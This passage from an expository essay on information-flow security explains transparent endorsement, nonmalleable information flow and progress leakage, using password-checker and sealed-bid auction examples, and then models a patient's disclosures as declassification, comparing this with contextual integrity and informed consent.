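1. The automatic checker allows this assignment, because secret and trusted data may flow to a secret and untrusted variable.
2. The program endorses the guess, which is now "heron".
3. It compares "heron" with "heron" and finds a match.
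4. It declassifies the answer "yes", and the attacker gets in.

The attacker never reads the password. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that earlier languages accept this program because they don't limit how secret endorsed data can be.

Cecchetti (2021), in *Mechanisms for Provable Integrity Protection in Decentralized Systems*, traces the problem to an unstated assumption. A service that endorses an input usually assumes that whoever supplied it built it from information they had access to. An attacker can violate this assumption by supplying a pointer to the place in memory where the service keeps the password. Similarly, a student could write his name on a rival's sealed exam paper and get credit for answers he had never seen.

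### A bid that the bidder cannot read

Cecchetti and colleagues' other example is an auction in which Alice and Bob send sealed bids to an auctioneer they both trust. The confidentiality label on each bid says that nobody may read it unless Alice and Bob both agree. Suppose Alice bids 70:

1. Alice sends her bid, with an integrity label showing that it came from her.
2. The auctioneer endorses it, so that she can no longer change it by herself, and broadcasts it in sealed form.
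3. Bob runs `bob_bid := alice_bid + 1`. He cannot read either number, but his bid is now 71.
4. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid.
5. The auctioneer declassifies both bids, and Bob wins with 71.

Bob would win by 1 whatever Alice bid. In Chong and Myers's auctions, Alice worried that Bob might get her bid released before he chose his own. In this auction, her bid stays sealed until the end, and robust declassification permits the final release because both bids are trusted by then.

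Bob's trick is called mauling, which means changing untrusted data in a way that depends on other data one cannot read. "Malleable" encryption schemes allow this, because they let a person turn an encrypted number into an encryption of a related number without decrypting either. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) gives a more ordinary example, in which a program that has permission to write to a file but not to read it can still blank out the file's first page.

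### Transparent endorsement

Cecchetti and colleagues' remedy is transparent endorsement, under which a program may endorse data only if its supplier could read it. Garby and colleagues treat transparent and robust endorsement as different conditions, while *The Duality of Information Flow* (2026) treats transparent endorsement as one form of robust endorsement. Distinguishing the two matters because a program can decide to endorse without outside influence and still endorse a bid that the bidder couldn't read.

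The programmer repairs the password checker by labeling the guess public. The automatic checker then rejects the assignment `guess := password` because it would move secret data into a public variable. An attacker can now submit the right password only by knowing it or guessing it.

A guess can count as "public" here without being readable by everyone. Cecchetti and colleagues also adapted a small web application for sharing memos, in which each login attempt carries the label of the client who sent it. The server can endorse the attempt because that client can read it.

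Letting Alice read her own bid and Bob read his repairs the auction. Bob's assignment would then put information only Alice may read into a variable Bob may read, so the checker rejects it too.

It may seem odd that making a bid less secret makes the auction safer. The reason is that information may always flow towards more secrecy, so a more secret variable can receive it from more sources:

| Label on Bob's bid | Can Bob read it? | Can it be based on Alice's bid? | Is endorsing it transparent? |
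|---|---|---|---|
| readable only if both agree | no | yes | no |
| readable by Bob | yes | no | yes |

With the stricter label, Bob's bid was secret enough to contain Alice's.

### The rule and the voice operator

An automatic checker can enforce this condition by comparing labels. In Cecchetti and colleagues' notation, ℓ′ is the data's label before the endorsement and ℓ is its label afterwards. A right arrow selects the confidentiality part of a label, and a left arrow the integrity part, so B→ marks data that Bob may read and B← marks data that Bob vouches for. The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to", and ⊔ combines two labels into the stricter one, which for integrity is the less trusted. The label pc belongs to the information that led the program to reach the endorsement.

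The comparison needs a way to convert secrecy into trust. The voice operator, written ∇, does this by keeping the same principal and switching from confidentiality to integrity:

∇(p→) = p←

The last premise of the rule for endorsement is then:

ℓ′← ⊑ ℓ← ⊔ ∇((ℓ′ ⊔ pc)→)

Before a program can endorse data, the data must already be at least as trusted as the weaker of two levels: the level the endorsement would give it, and the voice of the combined secrecy of the data and whatever led the program to endorse it. More secret data must therefore already be more trusted. Public data always passes, because its voice is the lowest level of trust.

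The table shows the check for both examples, assuming the decision to endorse is itself public and trusted. T is the trusted system, U is the untrusted user, A and B are Alice and Bob, A∧B is Alice and Bob together, and ⊥ is the lowest level.

| Data to endorse | Trust before | Trust after | Voice of its secrecy | What the premise requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| secret guess | ⊥← | T← | T← | ⊥← ⊑ T← | rejected |
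| public guess | U← | T← | ⊥← | U← ⊑ ⊥← | accepted |
| Bob's bid, readable only if both agree | B← | (A∧B)← | (A∧B)← | B← ⊑ (A∧B)← | rejected |
| Bob's bid, readable by Bob | B← | (A∧B)← | B← | B← ⊑ B← | accepted |

For instance, the more secret version of Bob's bid does not satisfy the premise because only Bob vouches for it, and data that only Bob vouches for may not flow to a place that also requires Alice to vouch for it.

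The rule also requires an endorsement to leave the data's confidentiality unchanged, so it cannot also declassify the data. The decision to endorse must be at least as trusted as the result, which is close to what Sabelfeld and Sands wanted from robust endorsement.

### How endorsement mirrors release

Cecchetti and colleagues use a matching rule for declassification. It relies on the view operator, written Δ, which converts trust into secrecy:

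Δ(p←) = p→

ℓ′→ ⊑ ℓ→ ⊔ Δ((ℓ′ ⊔ pc)←)

This puts into labels the earlier requirement that both the data and the decision to release it be trusted. Release therefore requires enough integrity, and endorsement requires low enough secrecy. With two levels of each, the rules come to this:

| Data that starts as | Can the program declassify it? | Can the program endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| secret and trusted | yes | no need |
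| public and untrusted | no need | yes |
| secret and untrusted | no | no |

The guess in the faulty password checker was secret and untrusted, as was Bob's bid from Alice's point of view.

The two conditions on a program's behaviour are symmetric in the same way. Transparent endorsement compares the same four runs as robust declassification. *Security-Typed Languages*, notes by Eilers, Matache and Rehman (2019) on a lecture by Myers, shows these runs as the corners of a square. Robust declassification compares public data between runs with the same attack but different secrets, while transparent endorsement compares trusted data between runs with the same secret but different attacks. Transparent endorsement requires that if two attacks have the same effect on trusted data under one secret, they have the same effect under any other. Cecchetti and colleagues exclude a few uninteresting cases,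 such as a choice between two secrets that happen to be equal.

To apply this to the password checker, consider only its first line and compare an attacker who supplies the word "heron" with one who copies the password. The value that the program endorses is:

| | The attacker supplies "heron" | The attacker copies the password |
|---|---|---|
| The password is "heron" | heron | heron |
| The password is "otter" | heron | otter |

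The two attacks have the same effect if the password is "heron" and different effects if it is "otter". The secret changes what the attacker can do to trusted data, so the endorsement isn't transparent. The repair makes the second attack impossible. Any two different guesses then produce different endorsed values whatever the password is, which satisfies the condition.

Cecchetti and colleagues proved that their rules guarantee transparent endorsement in programs that never declassify anything. The full password checker declassifies information, so it needs their combined condition, nonmalleable information flow.

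The behavioural condition also has a gap. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023) gives two programs that let untrusted data into trusted variables only after consulting a secret:

```
if secret = 1 then trusted := untrusted
```

```
if secret = 1 then trusted1 := untrusted
else trusted2 := untrusted
```

The shorter program fails the condition, because the secret determines whether the attacker has any influence on trusted data. The longer one passes, because he influences some trusted variable whatever the secret is. But if a later program copies only `trusted1` to an even more trusted variable, the secret determines whether his influence reaches that variable. Two programs that each satisfy the condition can violate it when combined.

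Kanniwadi and Myers restate transparent endorsement without referring to endorsement statements. A program satisfies their definition if, for every attacker, there is an equally effective attacker who reads nothing and cannot maul. Their definition differs from Cecchetti and colleagues' on an auction that endorses Bob's mauled bid but always announces 0 as its result. The auction fails Cecchetti and colleagues' definition because the endorsement took place, but it satisfies Kanniwadi and Myers's because the mauling did not affect anything the auction produced.

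### Whether the content is true or harmless

Transparent endorsement doesn't check whether the data is correct. A doctor who deliberately recommends a dangerous dose can read her own advice, so endorsing it is transparent. The condition can also block good data. If a courier brings a patient a sealed letter from her doctor and could have swapped it, the courier counts as a source of the letter but cannot read it. The patient would need other evidence that the letter came from the doctor, such as a signature, before she could endorse it.

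A condition about who can read the data also doesn't cover every danger in trusting outsiders. A service that accepts requests from strangers lets them influence what it does next as well as what data it uses. Cecchetti's dissertation describes attackers who stole tens of millions of dollars from each of two financial programs on the Ethereum blockchain by sending a second request before the program had finished handling the first. The attacks did not depend on secrets, so the condition would not have stopped them, and the dissertation develops separate protections.

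In one test by Garby and colleagues, a user asks a software agent to pay a bill described in a file. The agent takes the account number and the amount from the file and endorses them. It can't check them against a short list of acceptable values, because an account number could be almost anything. Robust endorsement ensures that the agent decided to trust these details before it read the file, but not that the account belongs to the right person. Garby and colleagues argue that the endorsement is legitimate because the user chose to trust the file by asking the agent to pay the bill in it. But that instruction would also cover a payment to a thief who had changed the account number.

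## What do the two protections guarantee together?

A password checker has to endorse the guess and then declassify the answer. Cecchetti and colleagues could not protect such a program by imposing robust declassification and transparent endorsement together, because each condition, in its basic form, stops working once a program uses the other kind of downgrade.

### Why the two conditions clash

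Take the repaired password checker, in which the guess is public. It gives these answers:

| | The attacker guesses "robin" | The attacker guesses "heron" |
|---|---|---|
| The password is "heron" | no | yes |
| The password is "otter" | no | no |

An attacker who guesses "robin" cannot tell the two passwords apart, but one who guesses "heron" can. Robust declassification requires that if one attack cannot tell two secrets apart, no other attack can, so the password checker violates it. Yet the program endorsed the guess so that the guess could affect the answer.

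Transparent endorsement has the same trouble with earlier declassifications. Suppose the patient tells her doctor whether she has fainted, and takes his advice on her dose only if she has:

```
told := declassify(fainted)
if told then dose := endorse(advice)
```

The doctor's advice determines `dose` if she has fainted and has no effect on it otherwise. Whether she has fainted is a secret, and it changes what an outsider can do to trusted data, which transparent endorsement forbids. But she had already chosen to tell the doctor this secret, so there is nothing wrong with letting it affect what happens next.

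### Comparing four runs step by step

Cecchetti and colleagues' combined condition, nonmalleable information flow, follows the runs as they unfold. It stops applying each protection once a downgrade of the other kind has made the runs differ. Take two secrets and two attacks, which give four runs:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret 1 | t₁₁ | t₁₂ |
| Secret 2 | t₂₁ | t₂₂ |

Each run is a sequence of events, which include every downgrade. Choose a corresponding event in each run. Write t for the run up to and including that event, and t⁻ for the part before it. Write ≈P when two sequences contain the same public events, and ≈T when they contain the same trusted events. The definition has two clauses:

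- **Release.** If t⁻₁₁ ≈T t⁻₁₂ and t⁻₂₁ ≈T t⁻₂₂, then t₁₁ ≈P t₂₁ implies t₁₂ ≈P t₂₂.
- **Endorsement.** If t⁻₁₁ ≈P t⁻₂₁ and t⁻₁₂ ≈P t⁻₂₂, then t₁₁ ≈T t₁₂ implies t₂₁ ≈T t₂₂.

The release clause applies robust declassification as long as the choice of attack has not affected trusted data. The endorsement clause applies transparent endorsement as long as the choice of secret has not affected public data. Both clauses must hold for all secrets, attacks and attackers, apart from some uninteresting cases described below.

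The repaired checker now passes. Once it has endorsed "robin" in one column and "heron" in the other, the trusted events differ, so the release clause no longer compares those attacks. It still compares attacks that led to the same endorsed guess, and those always get the same answer. Cecchetti and colleagues reason that if a downgraded value is the same in both runs, the program might as well have started with that value downgraded.

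The faulty checker, whose guess is secret, still fails. The endorsement clause applies because nothing public depends on the password before the answer appears. Supplying "heron" still has the same effect as copying the password only when the password is "heron".

Two runs are enough to expose a violation of noninterference. Showing that an attacker controls a release takes four, because one has to vary the secret to find out whether the program releases anything, and vary the attack to find out whether the attacker controls the release. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* also arrives at four, using a definition based on knowledge. It describes a violation of robust declassification as two runs in which an observer learns something and two in which he does not, where the pairs differ in what an attacker writes.

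Cecchetti and colleagues also rewrote robust declassification and transparent endorsement in this step-by-step form. Nonmalleable information flow is the conjunction of these two revised conditions, but not of the original ones.

*The Duality of Information Flow* obtains a version of robustness by comparing only two runs, while keeping noninterference intact. In its language, a programmer can mark data as off limits to any computation that depends on, say, untrusted input. Inside such a computation, all values with that mark count as indistinguishable. The data's type already contains the restriction, so the ordinary comparison of two runs is enough. The paper's results have computer-checked proofs in Lean.

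### Data that no program can downgrade

One form of noninterference holds even in programs that declassify and endorse. Suppose two runs of a program differ only in an input that is both secret and untrusted. Cecchetti and colleagues proved that if their checker accepts the program, everything public or trusted is the same in both runs. Such a program therefore cannot release that input in two stages, by endorsing it and then declassifying it or the reverse.

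They apply the rule to a program that Wittbold and Johnson published in 1990. It deals with an insider, who may see secrets, and an outsider, who may not:

```
pad := a random bit
send pad to the insider
reply := a bit from the insider
send (pad XOR reply) to the outsider
```

XOR gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The outsider does not know `pad`, so the bit he receives from the last line should mean nothing to him. But if the insider replies with `pad XOR z`, where z is another secret bit, the outsider always receives z. For example, if z is 1 and `pad` is 0, the reply is 1 and the outsider receives 1. If z is 1 and `pad` is 1, the reply is 0 and he again receives 1.

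Robust declassification does not prevent this if the programmer endorses the reply before releasing the result. The endorsement fails under Cecchetti and colleagues' rules because the reply is both secret and untrusted.

Which data counts as secret and untrusted depends on the attacker. Ren and colleagues point out that a condition covering every imaginable attacker would forbid every downgrade, since one such attacker can alter everything and read nothing, which makes practically all data both secret and untrusted to him. They therefore assume that an attacker who can use someone's authority to alter data can also use it to read data. This assumption doesn't rule out mauling. In the auction, Bob could alter his bid on his own authority, but he also needed Alice's authority to read it.

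### Matching a real attacker with a weaker one

Kanniwadi and Myers object that the 2017 definition depends on downgrade events inside the program, which no outside observer need be able to see. Their replacement comes from cryptography, where researchers call it the real-ideal paradigm. To show that some power is useless to an attacker, one shows that an attacker without it could have produced the same results. A program p is secure if:

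for every real attacker R, there is an ideal attacker I such that p behaves the same with I as with R.

The same ideal attacker has to work for every starting memory, so nobody can choose him to suit a particular secret. "Behaves the same" covers the program's trusted outputs and anything the attacker announces, which tests what he knows. If a program lets an attacker read a variable that always holds 42, an ideal attacker who cannot read it can still announce 42. If the variable holds a secret, the ideal attacker cannot match the real attacker's announcement.

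Kanniwadi and Myers define three kinds of restricted attacker. A *passive* attacker alters nothing. An *incurious* attacker reads nothing once the program has started. A *nonmauling* attacker may alter untrusted variables, but has to supply the new values himself. For example, he can set a bid to 71 but not to "Alice's bid plus 1". Four security conditions follow from different restrictions on the ideal attacker:

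| Condition | What the ideal attacker may alter | What he may read as the program runs |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | nothing (passive) | nothing (incurious) |
| Robust declassification | nothing (passive) | public variables |
| Transparent endorsement | untrusted variables, using his own values (nonmauling) | nothing (incurious) |
| Nonmalleable information flow | untrusted variables, using his own values (nonmauling) | public variables |

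The program `p := u * s` still fails robust declassification, because a passive attacker cannot announce `s`. The faulty password checker fails nonmalleable information flow. A real attacker gets in by copying the password, whatever it is, but a nonmauling attacker who does not know the password would have to pick a word that is right for only one password.

Nonmalleable information flow is the strictest of the three conditions that allow downgrades in the 2017 version, because it requires both of the others, but it is the most lenient in the 2026 version. A passive attacker never mauls, so any program that satisfies either robust declassification or transparent endorsement also satisfies nonmalleable information flow. The repaired password checker satisfies the step-by-step form of robust declassification but not Kanniwadi and Myers's form, because a passive attacker cannot enter a guess.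 Anyone who calls a program "robust" therefore needs to specify which definition they are using.

### Where the definitions disagree

The 2017 version of nonmalleable information flow rejects the auction that endorses Bob's mauled bid but always announces 0, while Kanniwadi and Myers's version accepts it. The two versions of transparent endorsement also differ on this auction.

Judging a program by its outputs seems right if the program is finished. If someone may extend it later, the stricter verdict is a useful warning, because new code might use the endorsed bid.

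Attackers who use their powers badly cause a different problem. Kanniwadi and Myers adapt this example from the 2017 paper:

```
if s = 1 then p := u1
else p := 1 - u2
```

Here `s` is secret, `p` is public, and the attacker can change `u1` and `u2`, which both start at 0. The final value of `p` is:

| | `s` is 1 | `s` is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker only watches | 0 | 1 |
| The attacker sets `u1` to 1 | 1 | 1 |

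An attacker who just watches learns the secret, and one who interferes only hides it from themselves. But a simple four-run comparison would reject the program, because one attack reveals nothing and the other reveals `s`. Cecchetti and colleagues call the attack that reveals nothing "inept" and exclude it with a six-condition definition.

Both definitions accept the program, but Kanniwadi and Myers's newer one does so without a special exclusion. A passive attacker learns `s` from `p`, and can then work out what the inept attacker would have seen and announce it.

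### An attacker confined to the marked points

Programmers who use these languages often review a program's security by focusing on its `declassify` and `endorse` statements. Cecchetti and colleagues partly supported this practice by proving that if two runs differ only in their secrets and look different to the public, at least one of them contains a downgrade. On its own, this result is weak reassurance, since it has the same form as naive release, which allowed an unauthorized postscript because the clinic's letter was authorized.

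Kanniwadi and Myers prove a much stronger guarantee. They define a *downgrade-restricted* attacker, who can only choose the value being endorsed, without mauling, when an `endorse` statement runs, and read the result when a `declassify` statement runs. He doesn't get this access at a downgrade that releases nothing new to him or gives him no new influence.

They prove that if their checker accepts a program, every real attacker has an equivalent downgrade-restricted attacker. A real attacker may read public variables and change untrusted ones at any point in such a program, but he can achieve nothing more than he could by acting only at the marked points. The clinic's program lacks this property because a downgrade-restricted attacker can read the letter, but he cannot match a real attacker who reads the postscript and announces that the patient is pregnant.

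The proof constructs the ideal attacker, who works as follows:

1. Before the program starts, he copies its public variables and its text, and sets up a copy of the real attacker.
2. At each ordinary line, he runs the line on his copy of the variables and lets the copied attacker read and alter them. The checker has made sure that no secret enters a public variable here, so his copies of the public variables stay accurate.
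3. If a branch depends on a secret, he skips it, because nothing public can change inside it.
4. At a declassification, he cannot work out the result, so he reads it from the running program.
5. At an endorsement, he looks up the value that the copied attacker has chosen and supplies it to the running program.
6. Throughout, he announces whatever the copied attacker would announce.

The fourth and fifth steps show why the checker needs both rules. If the checker let a program declassify untrusted data, the real attacker could have altered that data beforehand, and the ideal attacker might read a different result. If it let a program endorse secret data, the ideal attacker would not know what value to supply.

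All four conditions in the earlier table follow from this theorem. A downgrade-restricted attacker never mauls, so every program that the checker accepts has nonmalleable information flow. If the program contains no endorsement that gives the attacker influence, he is also passive, and the program satisfies robust declassification. If it contains no declassification that reveals anything to him, he is incurious, and the program satisfies transparent endorsement. If it contains neither, it satisfies noninterference.

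A reviewer can use the theorem to find which points to check, but the theorem does not limit what a program does there. A program that runs `public := declassify(password)` passes the checker, and so can one that lets a thief try every code at a cash machine. A separate policy has to limit what and how much a program may release.

Kanniwadi and Myers checked all their proofs in about 5,000 lines of code for Rocq, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. They wrote every theorem and lemma statement by hand, and the AI system Claude helped prove a few minor lemmas. The proofs cover IMPTHREAT, a small language they designed with assignments, branches, loops, outputs and the two downgrades, but no random choices. The theorem assumes that nobody changes sides or delegates new authority while a program runs.

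Cecchetti and colleagues' theorems cover a different language, in which programs can pass functions to one another but always finish. These theorems, too, assume that trust between principals is fixed.

### What a program reveals by stopping

IMPTHREAT programs can run forever. Kanniwadi and Myers's theorem treats a run that hangs as equivalent to any run that produced the same events up to that point. To keep this from making security trivial, they forbid the ideal attacker to freeze a program by himself.

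The leniency also makes it hard to combine results. Suppose one run outputs 1 and then 2, another outputs 1 and then hangs, and a third outputs 1 and then 3. The run that hangs is equivalent to each of the other two, but those two are not equivalent to each other. So even if each run in a chain is equivalent to the next, the first and last may not be equivalent.

A program can also give away a secret by hanging. If a friend denies every false rumour about her new job and stops replying when someone guesses correctly, they can infer the answer from her silence. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (Cecchetti, 2025) extends the combined protection to what an observer learns from whether a program continues.

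A program has leakage-free progress if the visible events so far determine whether another visible event will follow. A program that publishes its secret and then finishes meets this condition, because the secret leaks through the content of the event. Cecchetti proved that noninterference against an observer who can detect hanging is equivalent to leakage-free progress combined with the usual noninterference, which ignores hanging.

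Useful programs often break leakage-free progress as well, so Cecchetti relaxes it as before, by comparing four runs. The relaxed condition, nonmalleable progress leakage, requires that an attacker not control what a program reveals by continuing or stopping, and that a secret not affect the attacker's power to make the program continue or stop.

The paper's example is a phone app that shows attractions near the user. The phone knows her exact location, but the app's server should learn only her region. Any of these steps might hang:

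| Step that might hang | What determines whether it finishes | May the program reveal that it finished? |
|---|---|---|
| The phone finds her location | secret and trusted | yes |
| The app goes through the attractions in her region | public and untrusted | yes |
| The app runs a loop that depends on her exact location | secret and untrusted | no |

Poor reception can stop the phone from finding her location, which reveals a little about where she is. The developer may reasonably accept that leak. But a malicious app maker could write the last kind of loop so that it hangs only at a particular address, then check whether the server receives anything more. The rule for data therefore applies here too, and nobody may downgrade what is both secret and untrusted.

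Programmers mark a permitted release with a command that runs a piece of code and then reveals that the code has finished. A second program can insert these commands automatically. If any acceptable arrangement exists, this second program finds one with no unnecessary commands. A reviewer can then see every place where the original program might leak information by stopping.

Cecchetti verified all the theorems in Rocq under one assumption, that a loop that never gets stuck on an error either ends, hangs during one of its repetitions, or repeats forever. Rocq's default logic cannot prove this, but Cecchetti showed separately that it follows from classical logic.

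The language is small and handles only numbers. It also has no commands for declassifying or endorsing data, so the proofs do not cover a password checker that might also leak by hanging. Cecchetti expects adding those commands would probably not weaken security but would make the proofs considerably longer.

The observer in this model sees the order of events but not how long they take. The server that took twice as long when its secret was zero would therefore still reveal that secret to anyone who timed it.

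## Can a person's disclosures be modelled as declassification?

Nobody seems to have published a model that treats a person's telling a secret as declassification, so the mapping below is new and built from the definitions above. The nearest precedent is *Confidentiality enforcement by hybrid control of information flows* (2017), which describes a computer system for sharing selected information with a partner who might also be an attacker. Information can leave the protected part of the system only through declassification, and a component called the censor checks that each transfer is harmless.

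In the mapping, a person is a principal and her private states are her secret data. Every listener is another principal, and telling a listener something is a declassification to that listener alone:

```
doctor := declassify(diagnosis)
```

Declassification can model people's disclosures only if each person can release their own secrets. *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000) explains that in earlier systems for controlling information flow, declassification required the authority of a universally trusted principal. No person has that authority over everyone else's secrets. Under the decentralized label model, owners can release their own information, as a patient does when she tells someone about her illness.

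Modelling a person's disclosures as declassification requires a permission that exists apart from her remarks and covers what she is willing to tell, to whom and on what terms. If speaking deliberately were enough to authorize a remark, the model would permit anything she chose to say. With a separate permission, she can violate her own terms, for instance by blurting something out after a few drinks. A blush that reveals a secret also counts as a leak, because she never released the secret.

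### The patient's terms

Suppose a hospital finds that the patient faints because of an inherited disorder of the heart's rhythm. Her hospital record gives this diagnosis and also describes a period of depression. She is willing to tell her own doctor the diagnosis, in his consulting room, once he has promised to keep it confidential. Each of the four dimensions of declassification excludes a breach that the other three would allow:

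| Dimension | Her terms | A breach of this term alone |
|---|---|---|
| What | the diagnosis but not the record | she hands over the whole record |
| Who | she tells him herself | her husband tells him |
| Where | to the doctor, in his consulting room | she tells him in a crowded waiting room |
| When | after he promises confidentiality | she tells him and then he promises |

As a program, her permission would be:

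```
if place = consulting_room and promised then
    doctor := declassify(diagnosis)
```

"Who" does not appear in the program because it depends on ownership. Her husband could write the same lines, but he would lack the authority to run them.

The test for "what" compares two versions of the patient who have the same diagnosis, only one of whom has been depressed. If the patient reveals only the diagnosis, both versions will tell the doctor the same thing in the same way. If the one who has been depressed hesitates before she answers, the doctor may learn more than the diagnosis. For a program, a checker can make this comparison by analysing the code. Nobody can repeat a consultation after changing the patient's past, so the claim that she revealed only the diagnosis depends on a judgment about how she would have behaved if her past had been different.

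### An impostor on the phone

Suppose she is also willing to give the clinic her diagnosis by phone. A stranger calls, claims to be from the clinic and asks for it, and she tells him. As in the earlier impostor case, exfiltration is 0 and her decision rule works normally. Checking who owns the secret doesn't reveal a problem either, because it was her own.

Robust declassification does reveal one. These are the four runs it compares:

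| | The stranger only listens | The stranger poses as the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| She has the disorder | he hears nothing | he hears that she has it |
| She does not have it | he hears nothing | he hears that she does not |

A stranger who only listens cannot tell the two cases apart, but one who lies can. The fault lies in her decision to release the secret, which depended on something the caller supplied:

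```
if caller_says_clinic then
    caller := declassify(diagnosis)
```

She could repair this by hanging up and ringing the number on her appointment letter. A stranger's claims would then no longer determine whether she told him anything. The repair works only if she is right about what strangers can influence. For example, callers can fake the number displayed on her phone, so she should treat it as untrusted.

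The model therefore explains what went wrong, but the flaw it identifies is in her way of deciding, which would be just as fragile if no stranger ever rang. We could fault the stranger instead by saying that he violated her boundary because he learned more by interfering than he could have by listening, but then a doctor who asks her a question would violate it too.

### Why answering a question needs an endorsement

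The patient might not mention her fainting unprompted, but she tells the doctor about it if he asks. His choice to ask affects what she releases, so her answer is not robust. His good intentions make no difference, because the "attacker" in Myers and colleagues' definition may be an ordinary user of the program. Strict robustness would let her volunteer facts but not answer questions. Even the promise of confidentiality violates robustness, because the doctor decides whether to give it and she speaks only if he does.

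The company that lets a buyer choose between two reports had the same difficulty, and the solution was qualified robustness. The patient can likewise endorse the question before she answers it:

```
topic := endorse(question)
if topic = "fainting" then doctor := declassify(fainted)
if topic = "diagnosis" then doctor := declassify(diagnosis)
```

Endorsing the question means only that the patient doesn't mind which of the two subjects the doctor raises, not that she believes anything. She would mind if the program had another line that revealed her bank PIN on request. A patient who would answer anything a doctor asked has therefore endorsed too much, and she needs to limit what she will reveal as well as who may ask.

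The decision to endorse must also be hers, but in the impostor's call the stranger makes it:

```
if caller_says_clinic then topic := endorse(question)
```

In the consulting room, by contrast, she did not have to take the doctor's word for who he was, because she had gone to the clinic herself and its receptionist had sent her in. Qualified robustness can therefore distinguish the doctor from the impostor, which strict robustness could not. But if she endorses the caller's claim to be from the clinic, everything she does afterwards follows the rules, and her mistake was to believe him before she disclosed anything.

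*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) separates two judgments she must make about a question: whether the context calls for the information, and whether the asker is entitled to it. The impostor's story made it seem that the context called for her diagnosis, but he was not entitled to it. Her own doctor might be entitled to it but ask at a neighbour's party, where the context doesn't call for it.

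### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, is the main rival to declassification as an account of good disclosures. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the legitimate norms of its social context, such as healthcare or education. These norms specify the sender, recipient, subject, type of information and "transmission principle", a condition on the flow. In the consultation, the patient is both sender and subject, the doctor is the recipient, the diagnosis is the type of information, and the transmission principle is confidentiality.

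Much of this overlaps with the dimensions of declassification. The type of information corresponds to "what", the sender to "who" and the recipient to "where", while many transmission principles are conditions on "when". The subject of the information has no counterpart, because labels record who owns data, not whom it describes.

Consent is one of many possible transmission principles. Nissenbaum mentions search warrants, which replace the subject's consent with a judge's authorization. She also cites a US health-privacy rule that lets patients see their own psychotherapy notes only if their psychiatrist approves. On this view, people do not always have the final say over information about them.

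In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), Barth, Datta and colleagues expressed part of the theory in a formal logic, in which norms can refer to past and future actions. In *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, Datta, Blocki and colleagues explain how the norms combine. A positive norm permits a flow if some condition holds, and a negative norm permits it only if some condition holds. A flow must satisfy at least one applicable positive norm and every applicable negative norm. For example, the US health-privacy law HIPAA has a positive norm that lets hospitals disclose health information for treatment. It also has a negative norm that requires a patient's authorization to use or disclose psychotherapy notes, with exceptions such as their author using them for treatment.

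Norms can also create duties that apply after a disclosure. HIPAA requires hospitals to let patients opt out of being listed in a directory. If a patient is in a coma, the hospital may list her without asking, but it must offer her the choice once that becomes practicable. Conditions on declassification mostly concern what happened before the release, so they express this kind of duty less easily.

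A deeper difference is that contextual integrity concerns whether a flow is appropriate, which is not the same as whether the person welcomes it. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or avoid them, and so endanger themselves and others. Medical secrecy therefore serves the purposes of healthcare as well as the patient's interests. But the same purposes may justify telling public health officials about a communicable disease against a patient's wishes. In a model where only owners can declassify, that report would be a leak. Such a model would correctly reflect that the patient did not welcome the crossing, but contextual integrity seems a better guide to whether it was permissible.

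Nissenbaum starts from a presumption in favour of established norms because she sees them as a settled compromise between different interests. She acknowledges the objection that they may persist because they suit the powerful, and hopes that careful evaluation would expose this.

The norms also usually refer to roles, not individuals. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) applies contextual integrity to a document retrieval system and labels each document with the roles that may receive it. A label can include "Doctor" but not a particular physician, although anyone requesting a sensitive document must also have an authorized relationship with its subject. A patient might want to tell all the doctors treating her except one who is her cousin. Declassification to named principals can express this directly.

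Contextual integrity has no general test of whether the recipient steered the disclosure. For example, a norm that patients may tell their doctors about their symptoms would permit a patient's answer however the doctor obtained it, unless the norm's transmission principle also restricted the doctor's methods.

### The conditions of valid consent

Another approach is to ask whether the person validly consented to the disclosure. The usual conditions are that she is competent to decide, has the relevant information and agrees voluntarily. The Belmont Report of 1979, which *«Boundaries», Part 3a* refers to when discussing respect for autonomy, similarly requires information, comprehension and voluntariness for research, and calls for extra protection for people whose capacity to decide is limited.

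Declassification does not account for whether a person is competent to decide what to disclose. A patient confused by a fever might volunteer things she would normally keep to herself. The ownership rule permits the release because she owns the information, and robust declassification permits it because no outsider has steered her. Biba's integrity policy does not account for competence either.

Robustness comes closer to capturing voluntariness. A blackmailer who threatens to ring the patient's employer unless she reveals her diagnosis influences the release, but so does an anaesthetist who warns her that hiding a heart disorder could be fatal during surgery. The Belmont Report defines coercion as a threat of harm made to obtain compliance, which covers the blackmailer's threat but not the anaesthetist's warning. The patient could endorse the warning and refuse to endorse the threat, but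 the formal conditions do not require her to.

The requirement for information conflicts with robustness. Suppose the clinic sells diagnoses to a drug company, and the patient would keep hers to herself if she knew. Informed consent requires the doctor to tell her about the sale so that she can take it into account, but strict robustness requires that nothing he says affect her decision. Because the news would change her decision, her disclosure fails the version of robustness that compares any two attacks. The version that compares an active attacker with a passive one permits the doctor to keep quiet about the sale while she volunteers her diagnosis, because he has done nothing. She can resolve the conflict by endorsing what he says about the sale, but the model still does not require him to mention it.

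Being informed and free to refuse may not be enough either. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) proposes an alternative to "notice-and-consent", the usual approach to privacy on US websites. Nissenbaum (2019) explains that under notice-and-consent, a company counts as respecting people's privacy whatever it does with their data, as long as it notified them and let them refuse.

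### When the listener passes it on

In the decentralized label model, telling the doctor makes him a reader of the diagnosis but not an owner, so he may know it but cannot release it to anyone else. This matches the promise of confidentiality, which Datta and colleagues describe as a ban on recipients sharing the information. The patient could also permit other readers. In an example from Bit by Bit's *6.6.3 Privacy*, many people would not mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor, but would object if he sold them to a marketing company.

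Software can enforce such limits because it keeps a label on every copy of the information. A doctor's memory has no such label, and he is physically able to tell anyone. "Readable only by the doctor" can therefore describe what is possible in a program, but among people it describes only what the doctor is allowed to do.

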